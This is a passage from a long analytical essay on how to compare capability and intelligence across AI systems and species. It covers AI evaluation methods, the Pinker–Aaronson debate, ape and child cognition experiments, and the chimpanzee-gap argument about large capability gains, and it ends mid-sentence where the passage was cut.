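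In this sense, a model is trying to add if addition explains its output better than any other activity does. Trying does not require a will or a conscious intention. Experimenters can test for it by changing the question. A model that is adding should change its answer if they replace 23 with 24, but not if they write "the sum of 23 and 34" instead of "23 + 34". A model ordered to output 57 would give the same answer to 24 + 34, which shows that it was not adding. The experimenters discard outputs that were not attempts, count the successes among the rest, and repeat the exercise under other conditions. If the model hardly ever tried, the result is weak evidence about whether it can add.

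On this account, a model can have a capability that it rarely shows. Developers train models to refuse requests for hate speech, but some prompts still produce it. Harding and Sharadin conclude that the training mainly changes how often a model tries and leaves the capability intact. If a filter blocked all such output, the model would keep its generic ability, although the model and filter together would lack it.

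The definition has trouble with a being that cannot try. If training worked so well that no prompt ever got a model to attempt hate speech, most people would say the model had lost the ability, but it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. The definition also has trouble with people who dance well but stumble when they try to. Harding and Sharadin mention a possible repair, which is to require that some action available to the being would lead to success. For the dancer, this might be listening to the music.

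A bigger weakness for comparing species is that "some conditions" sets no limit on help. A pupil who cannot do long division today might be able to after a month of lessons. Harding and Sharadin avoid part of this problem by counting a retrained model as a different model, but a pupil is still the same person after those lessons. Without a stated limit on lessons, time and tools, "can" means "could, with any amount of help", which may give a very different answer for a chimpanzee.

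### How much the conditions matter

Capability also requires some minimum reliability. Harding and Sharadin describe a program that picks every piece of text at random. It has some chance of writing any given proof, but nobody would say it can do mathematics. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds for a model's chance of success within a fixed computing budget. It treats success as statistically impossible below a threshold very close to zero, and counts the task as reliably solvable above a much higher one. Many tasks fall in between, where "can" and "cannot" are both misleading. "Impossible" here applies only to the current model and the stated budget.

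The choice of threshold can change a result severalfold. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate. To find it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has the model attempt them, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, a horizon of about an hour at a 50 percent success rate and about 15 minutes at 80 percent. The 50 percent figure may be useful to someone who checks every result, but a user who cannot check may want a success rate above 80 percent.

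METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) reports a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The measure therefore cannot show how far apart two models are if both are above 16 hours.

Software can matter as much as reliability. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's visual puzzles, consists of interactive environments that humans can solve in full. To take part, a language model needs a harness, software that passes it the state of the environment and carries out its moves. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that the model scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the text the model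 has available while it works. Both results came out on the same day, so the difference was not due to progress in the model. The foundation uses 62.7 percent for comparisons with other models, but 99.9 percent is an equally accurate measure of what the model can do with the extra software.

### Ranking minds by what they can do

One mind is at least as capable as another if it can do everything the other can do under the same conditions. It is more capable if it can also do something the other can't. This comparison doesn't require a unit of capability or weights for different tasks. For example, a chess program that beats everyone an older version beats, and a few stronger players as well, is more capable at chess.

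However, it leaves many pairs unranked. A pocket calculator can give the square root of 7,318,204 within a second, a chess program can beat a grandmaster, and a ten-year-old can retell a story she has just heard. Each can do something the others can't, so none is at least as capable as another. Mathematicians call a ranking that orders only some pairs a partial order. A longer list of tasks would not help, since Leike and Hutter's result implies that no agent ranks above any other across all the environments a computer could simulate.

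Counting tasks doesn't settle the unranked cases, because the count depends on how someone divides the tasks. "Multiply two three-digit numbers" is one task, or 810,000 tasks if each ordered pair of numbers counts separately. Dividing stories the same way could put the child ahead. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, describes three common ways to combine a system's results: taking the average, the best or the worst. If the list contained only the square root, the chess game and the story, then the calculator, the program and the child would each score one third on average, 1 at best and 0 at worst. Unequal weights would break the tie, but someone would again have to choose them.

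For very different minds, "the same conditions" cannot mean identical ones, so Dowe and Hernández-Orallo want a suitable interface for each species. Harding and Sharadin similarly argue that testers should find the conditions under which each model does best, provided it is really attempting the task. A reasonable compromise is to equalise whatever does part of the work, such as time, tools and lessons, and adapt only the interface. OpenAI's context features are hard to classify under this rule because they may just let the model use what it has, like a pair of glasses, or they may do part of the work for it, like notes prepared by somebody else.

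Extra resources may make a being less capable, even if it is able to ignore them. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) describes an experiment with a swarm of warehouse robots that suggests this. Some robots could locate a box exactly, and others only to within a quarter of the area. Some could diagnose their own faults, and others could only detect them. The swarm was not most efficient when it had the most detailed information of both kinds. A child with a calculator is therefore at least as capable as the same child without one only if she knows when not to use it.

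### Pinker and Aaronson on an accelerated Einstein

*Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) shows why the choice between intelligence and capability matters. In it, Aaronson and the psychologist Steven Pinker debate whether general intelligence is a coherent idea. Like Chilson and Schwitzgebel, Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. Whether a basketball strategy is intelligent, for example, depends on whether the team wants to win or lose and whether it plays under professional or college rules. Pinker adds that goals have to come from outside the system and that no physical system knows all the laws of its world. He infers that there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and environments", and that engineers will build better and better gadgets but no superintelligence.

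The basketball example shows that the same action can be clever for one goal and foolish for another, but not that each goal needs its own mechanism. A player who understands the game well is better placed than most both to win and to lose without the crowd noticing. Pinker's expectation of separate gadgets has not held up well either. He wrote in 2022 that no one was using GPT-3, a language model of the time, to answer email or to write articles or legal briefs. People now use a single language model for all of these.

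Aaronson, a computer scientist, admitted that he had no definition of general intelligence and instead described an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. It could do this by simulating Einstein's brain neuron by neuron, if thinking is a form of computation. Aaronson then added sped-up versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and others, with thousands of copies, and suggested that they would soon be the leading intellectual force on Earth.

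The example doesn't depend on assigning anyone an amount of intelligence. The fast Einstein could do everything the original could and meet many deadlines he could not, so it would be more capable. This doesn't show that it would also be more capable than Jane Austen, so the larger group makes a stronger case than Einstein alone.

Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". He mentioned quantum physics and Einstein's claim that only a world government could prevent humanity's self-destruction, and said that producing such advice in seconds would hardly be superintelligent. This is a good reason not to assume that someone brilliant in one field is brilliant in all of them. But Aaronson's argument requires only a mind that everyone would recognise as far beyond us at something important, and a mind that could do a thousand years of Einstein's physics might well qualify.

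Pinker also argued that a thousandfold speed-up achieves little in an exponentially large search, such as one through possible scientific theories, where the quality of the search matters more. Aaronson answered that the simulated Einstein would have the real one's talent for finding shortcuts as well as the extra speed. That is a fair answer for any problem Einstein would have solved in a thousand years, but neither of them can say which problems those are.

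Pinker's strongest point was that thinking faster doesn't speed up experiments. Suppose a ten-year project consists of five years of thinking and five years of waiting for results. Thinking a thousand times faster would shorten it to just over five years. Aaronson had already granted that his sped-up Einstein would have to wait what felt like a very long time for human physicists to report back. The speed-up would therefore help much more in mathematics than in medicine.

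A month later the discussion turned to the general factor, *g*. The writer Sarah Constantin had noted that Pinker defends the validity of *g*, and asked why it should not extend well beyond the highest human level. Pinker replied in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, published by Aaronson, and compared *g* to an overall score in the pentathlon. Good swimmers may also tend to be good fencers, he argued, but the score does not explain how bodies work or how to build a super-athlete. He added that if superintelligence meant very high scores on IQ tests, it has existed since the 1970s, when simple programs could already beat people at parts of them, such as recalling strings of digits.

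This is convincing about *g*, which describes differences among humans, but it does not rule out a mind that is more capable than any human at nearly everything. Aaronson replied that people could recognise a mind that was to von Neumann as von Neumann was to an average person. He saw no reason to think that human brains are near the physical limit, since the birth canal and the energy supply restricted their size, and they did not evolve to do algebraic number theory. Minds more capable than ours may well be possible, but his comparison assumes that the step from an average person to von Neumann can be repeated in the same direction, which brings back the idea of intelligence as a quantity.

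### Predicting success on new tasks

The main objection to relying on capability alone is that a list of past successes gives no basis for predicting performance on other tasks. If a pupil has multiplied fifty pairs of numbers correctly, her teacher expects her to get the next one right because she seems to have learned a method. The teacher would expect much less of a pupil who copied fifty answers, even though his record is the same. Predicting success on a new task therefore requires assuming that some lasting trait produced the past successes.

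Hernández-Orallo cites a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that Sanghi and Dowe wrote in 2003. It took twelve IQ tests and averaged about 96, close to the human average of 100, with scores ranging from 59 to 112.5. The program recognised certain types of question and applied a ready-made solution to each, so it could not solve other types. As with the chess programs Chollet discusses, the skill that programmers had built in was little evidence of what the system could do on other tasks.

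Hernández-Orallo distinguishes two kinds of evaluation. Task-oriented evaluation measures how well a system does a specified job, such as translating technical documents. Ability-oriented evaluation looks for properties that help a system with a range of tasks, including new ones. An ability may be necessary but not sufficient for a task, as spatial ability is for driving. He recommends task-oriented evaluation for specialised systems and ability-oriented evaluation for general ones. Meertens and colleagues object that many specialised systems also need abilities, because they work in changing surroundings. For example, a delivery robot that has passed its test on one street still has to handle roadworks on others.

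Researchers often connect ability with success through a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve from a branch of psychology called item response theory. In its simplest form, with ability θ and difficulty *b* on the same scale, the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50 percent. It rises to 88 percent if ability is 2 units higher and falls to 12 percent if it is 2 units lower. Hernández-Orallo's fuller version of this model also accounts for guessing and for how steeply success rises with ability. With a guessing rate of 10 percent, even the weakest candidate has at least a 10 percent chance of success.

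Researchers estimate abilities and task difficulties together by finding the values that best fit a table of passes and failures. Unlike a bare list of successes, these estimates let researchers predict how someone will do on a task that person has not tried, if its difficulty is known from other people's results.

But the curve never reaches zero. At a gap of −10, the chance of success is still about 1 in 22,000, so anyone who uses the curve assumes that no task is strictly impossible for anybody. METR uses the same kind of curve for its time horizons, with the logarithm of a task's length as its difficulty. Horizons of an hour at 50 percent and 15 minutes at 80 percent imply odds of success of 1 to 4 on a four-hour task and 1 to 2,000 on a project of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. Nobody has observed that last figure, which comes from the formula, and an experimenter would need thousands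 of attempts to distinguish it from zero. A good fit on easier tasks is therefore no evidence that a chimpanzee has a small chance of doing algebra.

Measuring difficulty by how test-takers perform is also a problem, because a task that is hard for humans may be easy for a machine. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) instead rates tasks by how much they demand of a model on 18 scales. Each language model gets a curve for each scale, and together these form a profile of its abilities that does not depend on how other models did. The paper reports that the demand ratings can predict success on new tasks and benchmarks with high accuracy. This gives some reason to think the abilities are real and help explain performance, rather than only summarising old scores.

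A profile also requires a rule for how abilities combine. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight capabilities for each system and considers a range of rules, from those where strength in one capability makes up for weakness in another to those where the weakest capability largely decides the result. A pupil's excellent memory may make up for slow reasoning in a history test, but not in a proof that requires a step she cannot follow.

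### Turning capability back into one number

By contrast, the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the AI research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. It does this by fitting a logistic curve in which each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope. Models do not all need to have taken the same tests, as long as the tests overlap enough to connect them. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 125.8, GPT-5 scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra scores 167, according to Epoch AI's pages *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026).

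The index combines measurements of what models can do into a single number that looks much like a quantity of intelligence. It is more informative than a simple ranking because, on any one benchmark, a given difference in score always multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. But like the Celsius scale, it has no natural zero, so a score of 167 does not mean 11 percent more capability than 150. A single score also cannot show that one model is better at mathematics while another is better at law. This loss is tolerable for language models because their scores on different benchmarks mostly rise and fall together.

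The same method would fail for a calculator, a chess program and a child, because their successes hardly overlap. It would also fail for a chimpanzee that took only the tests Epoch AI uses, because the animal would get every question wrong and any sufficiently low score would fit that result about equally well. To put chimpanzees and humans on one curve, researchers need tasks at which both species sometimes succeed and sometimes fail.

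## How chimpanzees and humans compare in brains and in tests

Psychologists have designed tests that chimpanzees and young children can both pass some of the time. The two species score about the same on some of these tests, but children score far higher on others. Human brains are much larger than chimpanzee brains but differ very little in structure.

### Brain size and neurons

How much human and chimpanzee brains differ depends on the measure. A typical human brain weighs about 1.35 kilograms and a typical chimpanzee's about 0.4, a little over a threefold difference. *Equal Numbers of Neuronal and Nonneuronal Cells Make the Human Brain an Isometrically Scaled-Up Primate Brain* (Azevedo et al., 2009) estimated that humans have 86 billion neurons, the cells that process and pass on signals. About 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that is heavily involved in perception,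 planning and language. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* (Lancaster, 2024) reports that the human cortex has roughly twice as many neurons as that of other great apes, a difference of about 8 billion. It also reports that each human neuron has about four times as many spines, the small swellings that receive signals from other neurons. Multiplying the two ratios gives humans about eight times as many spines.

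None of these differences seems modest. The other great apes' brains are all much closer in size to one another than to ours. Lancaster calculates that a human fetus must produce the extra 8 billion neurons at a rate of almost 3 million an hour. The differences in structure are more modest. The human cortex has the same layers as a chimpanzee's and the same proportions of cell types, and nobody has yet confirmed a type of neuron that only humans have. Lancaster suggests that humans have more of the repeating units that make up the cortex, rather than units of a new design.

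Brain size alone does not rank species by intelligence, because elephants and sperm whales have larger brains than humans, at more than 4 kilograms and about 8 kilograms. Neuron counts have a similar problem. *The Elephant Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human figure. Nearly all of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for controlling movement, and only 5.6 billion were in the cortex. Counting only cortical neurons does not put humans first either. *Quantitative Relationships in Delphinid Neocortex* (Mortensen and colleagues, 2014) estimates that long-finned pilot whales have 37 billion, about twice as many as humans. The cerebellum may matter too, since it contains about 80 percent of the neurons in the human brain and contributes to memory, decisions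 and social understanding, according to *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* (Magielse, Heuer and colleagues, 2022).

Scott Alexander used the encephalization quotient, which adjusts for the extra brain tissue a large body needs, as a stand-in for intelligence. Magielse and colleagues put the human quotient at 7, meaning that our brains are seven times the size expected for a mammal of our weight, or at 3 when humans are compared with other primates. Capuchin monkeys have a higher quotient than gorillas, but gorillas tend to do better on cognitive tests.

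Willemet (2013), in *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals*, argues that the quotient is mistaken because no single relationship between brain and body size holds for all mammals. He plotted monkeys and apes together with insect-eating mammals and drew one line through both groups. The largest-brained monkeys and apes fell below the line, as if their brains were too small, while the smallest-brained insect-eaters fell above it. On his account, elephant and human brains are organised too differently for comparing their sizes to be informative. Comparing brain size makes more sense for chimpanzees and humans, which are close relatives with similarly organised brains, but nobody knows how much ability another billion neurons would add.

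### One set of tests for apes and children

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from reading or school. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average and lived in African sanctuaries.

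Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. The physical tasks dealt with space, quantities and causes. For example, participants had to track a reward as the experimenter moved it, or use the noise from a shaken cup to find food. In the social tasks, they had to copy a solution that someone had shown them, use another person's gestures to find food, or work out what someone was trying and failing to do.

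The tests were meant to distinguish between two hypotheses. If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should have led by about as much on physical tasks as on social ones. If humans have instead evolved special skills for learning from other people, the children should have led mainly on social tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
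|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causes | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **Social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' goals and gaze | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results support the second hypothesis and not the first. The overall pattern fits their conclusion, but the averages hide large differences between tasks. In one of the four tasks about causes, 74 percent of the chimpanzees succeeded in using a stick to reach a reward, compared with 23 percent of the children. The children did better on the other three. The stick task was a single trial but made up a quarter of the score for causes. Without it, the children would lead by 80 percent to 63 on causes, and by about 73 to 67 on physical tasks overall.

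The social average depends in a similar way on social learning, which had only three trials. Without those, the children's lead on the social tasks would shrink from 38 percentage points to 20. That is still well above their lead of about 5 points on the physical tasks, but the gap between the domains is smaller than in the published averages. Herrmann and colleagues also mention another possible explanation, that humans are better at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

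Other researchers have since given the tests to more species. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, found that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as the apes. *The lemur baseline* reports that three species of lemur did worse than apes on space but matched them on social tasks, although a chimpanzee's brain is more than 200 times the size of a mouse lemur's. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for birds. Brain size may matter little for these skills, or the tests may be too coarse to detect the differences, since an animal that guesses will be right a third or half of the time on many tasks. These results are a reason to be more cautious about the tie between chimpanzees and children.

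### Testing apes in human settings

Human adults give these tests, so only the children are dealing with a member of their own species. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* examines several studies in which children outscored apes. In all of them the apes were in cages and the children were not, and the groups also differed in age, preparation and how researchers had recruited them. Any of these differences could have caused some of the gap in scores.

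Cages may affect results because they put a barrier between the animal and the experimenter. *Testing dogs in ape-like conditions* cites a review of 71 studies in which participants had to find food by following a cue such as a pointing hand. Of the primates, 99 percent were tested with a barrier, compared with less than 1 percent of the dogs, and those few dogs did worse than dogs tested without one. But children aged 18 and 36 months made almost no mistakes with or without a barrier. In Herrmann's study the children also faced the experimenter through a plastic window, so a barrier alone is unlikely to explain their lead.

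Upbringing is harder to rule out. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* describes adult chimpanzees who had spent their first two years in poor conditions. They were slower than mother-raised chimpanzees to adapt when the experimenter switched which choice earned a reward, even though both groups had lived in the same place for the previous six years. One of the sanctuaries in Herrmann's study was Ngamba Island in Uganda, which takes in orphans rescued from the wild, whereas the German children were growing up with their families.

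Herrmann and colleagues addressed some of these worries in advance. In earlier studies, apes had shown no sign of doing worse on such tasks with a human partner than with another ape. The apes were also bolder than the children around new people and objects, and the bolder apes did no better on the social tasks, so shyness is a poor explanation for their low scores.

A recent experiment suggests that inattention may be a better explanation for chimpanzees' failures to follow human pointing. Melis, Rossano and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged*, hid tools in one of two boxes and gave each of nine chimpanzees a key that would open only one. When the experimenter silently pointed at the right box, the chimpanzees chose it 53 percent of the time, which is about chance. When she also called the animal's name and imitated the grunts chimpanzees make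 over food, they chose it 73 percent of the time. With the grunts and her gaze but no pointing, they chose it 46 percent of the time, so they were not just following the sounds.

Melis and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees looking for food pay little attention to anyone but competitors. They compare the chimpanzees' score of 73 percent with 64 percent for 14-month-old children and 77 percent for 18-month-olds. The study was small, and only six of the nine chimpanzees chose correctly at least nine times out of twelve. It still shows that two sounds can turn an apparent inability into a moderate ability, and that low scores on earlier pointing tests are weak evidence of what chimpanzees can understand.

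### The numeral memory test

In the best-known test on which a chimpanzee beat adult humans, the humans were the ones at a disadvantage. Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007), in *Working Memory of Numerals in Chimpanzees*, tested chimpanzees that had already learned the order of the numerals 1 to 9. Five numerals appeared at scattered positions on a touchscreen, and white squares then covered them. The participant had to touch the squares in ascending order of the hidden numerals. This takes working memory, the ability to hold information in mind briefly while using it.

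When the numerals stayed visible for 650 milliseconds, a young chimpanzee named Ayumu and a group of university students were right about 80 percent of the time. At 210 milliseconds, too short a time to look around the screen, the students fell to about 40 percent while Ayumu stayed near 80. Inoue and Matsuzawa compared his ability to eidetic, or "photographic", memory, and the result led to a popular belief that chimpanzees have better working memory than people.

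But Ayumu, unlike the students, had practised extensively. In *Memory for the Order of Briefly Presented Numerals in Humans as a Function of Practice* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009), two people matched Ayumu's accuracy after training on the task. In *Do Young Chimpanzees Have Extraordinary Working Memory?* (Cook and Wilson, 2010), two students did substantially better than Ayumu after training.

The claim that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans therefore has no good support. Even in the original study, the accuracy of Ayumu's mother, Ai, fell as the display time got shorter, so his score was not typical of his species. The evidence supports only a smaller claim, that at least one chimpanzee can do this task about as well as some practised adults. This is still surprising if one expects a brain a third the size of a human's to hold far less. But the task only requires remembering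 positions in a familiar order, and it gives little idea of how well a chimpanzee could keep track of the steps in an argument.

### Do chimpanzees weigh evidence?

A 2025 study in *Science* tested whether chimpanzees change their minds for good reasons. Its authors include Jan Engelmann and Hanna Schleihauf, according to Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*. The study took place at Ngamba Island and, according to Nautilus, consisted of five experiments with 15 to 23 chimpanzees each. A 2026 conference abstract, *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, describes four experiments, three of which closely match the press accounts of the *Science* study.

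In the first two experiments, 15 chimpanzees looked for food hidden in one of two places. Each chimpanzee received a clue, made a choice, received a second clue that favoured the other place, and chose again. Seeing the food was a strong clue, for example, and hearing it rattle was a weak one. An animal that always followed the latest clue would switch equally often whether the strong or the weak clue came first. The chimpanzees switched significantly more often when the weak clue came first, so they took the strength of both clues into account.

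The third experiment tested whether 22 chimpanzees would discount a clue that turned out to be worthless. In the sound version, a chimpanzee might choose a box because something rattled inside it, then see the experimenter take out a stone. The stone explained the rattle, so the rattle was no longer a reason to expect food. In a comparison condition, the experimenter took out a leaf, which could not have made the noise. In the visual version, the chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass, then discovered that it was a picture of an apple. In both versions, the chimpanzees switched to the other location more often when the new information undermined the original clue.

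The fourth experiment tested whether they took a competitor's choice into account. They changed their minds more often when the competitor had good evidence and they had none than when it was the other way round. This result is the weakest of the four. Its p-value of 0.043 means that a difference at least this large would turn up about 4 percent of the time if the competitor's evidence had no effect.

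These experiments make it hard to argue that only humans respond rationally to evidence. Two earlier findings also support this conclusion. *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* reports that apes went back to check when two equally strong clues conflicted. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* (Jones and Call, 2024) reports that chimpanzees who had not seen where the food went were more willing to exchange their choice for a smaller but certain reward.

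Researchers agree less about what goes on in the animals' minds. Engelmann told Scientific American that the behaviour is very hard to explain without some kind of reflection. Christopher Krupenye, who studies animal cognition and was not involved, agreed but did not want to say what form such reflection takes in an animal without language. Schleihauf thinks that asking each other for reasons and giving them may be what sets humans apart. The experiments also provide little information about the size of the gap between the species, since each involved only a few clues and hiding places, while a detective or a doctor may have to weigh dozens of clues that bear on one another.

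### Three explanations of the differences

Species may score differently on a test because researchers have not given each one suitable conditions. In 1985 the psychologist Euan Macphail proposed, as a null hypothesis, that vertebrate species do not differ in intelligence, either in kind or in amount. He excluded humans because he thought language set them apart. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, accept that species differ in amount but find no differences in kind among the animals they review.

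Their best example is a matching task, in which an animal sees a shape and must then pick the same shape from two options. Monkeys learn this and can do it with new shapes, which suggests that they grasp the idea of sameness. For years pigeons seemed unable to. Researchers then found that pigeons did as well with new shapes as monkeys did if they trained with three shapes instead of two and had to peck the first shape 20 times before the options appeared.

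The problem with this approach is that one can always blame a failure on a condition nobody has tried. Macphail admitted that no complete list of such conditions exists. Colombo and Scarf suggest that species differ in how much of this help they need, which is a real difference in capability under stated conditions.

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue in *Darwin's Mistake* that humans differ in kind from other animals. They accept that other animals can respond to relations they perceive, such as one cup being bigger than another, but think they can't reason about relations between relations. A person can see that a password is to an account as a key is to a lock, although passwords and keys look nothing alike. A simple test of this ability is to show a pair of identical shapes, such as two circles, and ask whether it goes with two squares or with a star and a cross.

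Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely Human Intelligence Arose from Expanded Information Capacity*, argue that humans can process more information and share more of it between systems such as memory, attention and learning. They think this difference in amount produces what look like differences in kind. Suppose following a rule requires keeping six things in mind at once. Someone who can manage only four will fail, however simple each part is, while someone who can manage seven may find it easy.

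Humans have many more cortical neurons than chimpanzees, apparently of the same types, which fits Cantlon and Piantadosi's account well. This evidence does not rule out Penn and his co-authors' account, because the same types of cells could be connected in a new way, as the same electronic parts can make a radio or a calculator.

Experiments on relations are more direct evidence. Lancaster notes, in support of a difference in kind, that no ape has produced sentences with one thought embedded in another, even after long training. Some apparent successes by animals may also have simpler explanations. For example, pigeons that sort large displays into "all the same" and "all different" may be judging how disordered each display looks. However, Fagot and Thompson (2011) reported in *Generalized Relational Matching by Guinea Baboons* that some baboons learned to match pairs by their relation after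 thousands of trials. If that result is sound, the ability is not entirely absent in other primates. Most of the baboons did not learn the task, though, and those that did needed far more training than a person would.

Herrmann's results count against Cantlon and Piantadosi's view that humans have more capacity of every sort, which predicts that children should be ahead on physical tasks as well. Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that evidence for specialised human abilities is mixed up with general differences in processing. Social tasks, for instance, may require an animal to handle more information. This is possible, but testing it would require physical and social tasks that make equal demands on memory and attention. Researchers could then gradually increase the number of things to remember. If capacity is what matters, chimpanzees should do well at relational tasks when there is little enough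 to remember and fail as the amount grows. If Penn and his co-authors are right, reducing the amount should not help much.

The case for a difference in degree is currently somewhat stronger than the case for a difference in kind, because several supposed differences in kind have shrunk when researchers changed the conditions. *One Biology and the Status of Humans* (Broom, 2025) argues that all human cognitive advantages are differences of degree, which is too confident given how few animals have passed even the simplest tests of relations between relations.

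### What the scores say about intelligence and capability

On Herrmann's tests, the largest gap in any domain was between 74 percent for two-year-old children and 36 percent for chimpanzees. These scores would not lead anyone to predict that only one of the two species would build spacecraft. Part of the reason is that the researchers chose tasks on which both species could score. On an algebra test, the two-year-olds would also have got zero. Because the study tested children before they started school, it helps show where the differences between the species begin, but it does not measure how large they become in adults.

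The scores are also hard to reduce to a single amount of intelligence for each species. Averaging the physical and social results gives 71 percent for the children and 52 percent for the chimpanzees, but this 19-point difference hides both the tie on physical tasks and the wide gap on social ones. It also hides the most suggestive result, that the children's greatest advantage was in learning from a demonstration. MacLean (2016) separates the question of what culture has added to human thinking from that of how humans became so dependent on culture. A two-year-old's readiness to copy other people bears on the second question.

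## Why similar brains produce very different achievements

Human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains, and two-year-old children do no better than chimpanzees on many physical tasks. Yet only humans have built cities and spacecraft. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued from this contrast that a fairly small improvement in a brain can enormously increase what its owner can do. Others reply that much of the gain came from knowledge that people inherit from earlier generations.

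### The argument from the chimpanzee gap

In its simplest form, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human brains differ only modestly from chimpanzee brains.
2. Human achievements differ enormously from chimpanzee achievements.
3. Nothing else of importance differs between the two species.
4. Therefore, small gains in intelligence can yield very large gains in capability.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky thinks brain size explains little of the difference in achievement, and that most of it comes from the brain's algorithms, the methods it uses to process information. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, had been enough to produce a human, evolution would probably have done so much sooner.

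Yudkowsky also argues that better brains kept being worth the energy they used. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19 percent. If extra thinking brought no further benefit, natural selection would favour a smaller brain that used less energy. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have continued to help them leave descendants. The inference is reasonable, but it concerns survival and reproduction. A larger brain could have made up for its energy use by helping its owner outwit neighbours, without leading to any new technology. He also admits that the argument gives almost no figures for how much each improvement helped.

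The first premise depends on what counts as modest. Yudkowsky says in a written debate with Christiano (2021) that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of our "brain tech" but less than 10 percent of our effect on the environment. Nobody has measured the first figure, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Scott Alexander gives a more concrete comparison in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. The number of neurons grew roughly fourfold from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee, and roughly fourfold again from chimpanzee to human. The first step had little visible effect on the world, while the second led to mathematics and nuclear bombs. This suggests that steps of ordinary size can have extraordinary results but usually do not.

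Few people would dispute the second premise. The third is the weakest, and Yudkowsky doesn't accept it as it stands. He points out that humans far outnumber chimpanzees and communicate far better, so the benefit of better brain algorithms "might be smaller than the moon landing would suggest". Any part of the gap that is credited to a large population or to writing can't also be credited to the brain.

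### Three hundred thousand years with similar brains

One way to test the third premise is to compare people who had similar brains but lived at different times. Fossils from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco show that people with brains about as large as ours lived roughly 300,000 years ago. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, so nobody farmed for the first 96 percent of those 300,000 years.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who lists four occasions when growth suddenly sped up: the appearance of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. The last two happened within a single species whose brains had not become noticeably larger.

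Brains of similar size can still differ. The shape of the human braincase kept changing until some time between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, and the brain's organisation may have changed with it. The economic historian Gregory Clark has suggested that conscientious British merchants and shopkeepers had more surviving children, so even later genetic change may have contributed to the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky treats this as a small qualification. He thinks the twenty-first century differs from the eleventh mainly because of a long series of discoveries, many of which depended on earlier ones. A new mutation is also unlikely to have caused farming, which began independently in several parts of the world among peoples who had lived apart for thousands of years.

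Vinding adds that the leap in human achievement came long after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Human capability grew enormously while brains changed little, so the third premise is false as it stands. The human brain may have been necessary for that growth, but it wasn't sufficient, or the growth would have come much earlier.

### Explorers who starved

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that cumulative culture explains the difference in achievement. People learn a technique from others, some of them improve it, and the next generation learns the improved version. Researchers call this "ratcheting" because the group keeps each improvement with little slipping back (*Chimpanzees' behavioral flexibility, social tolerance, and use of tool-composites*). Over many generations, ratcheting can produce technology that no individual could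 have invented in a lifetime.

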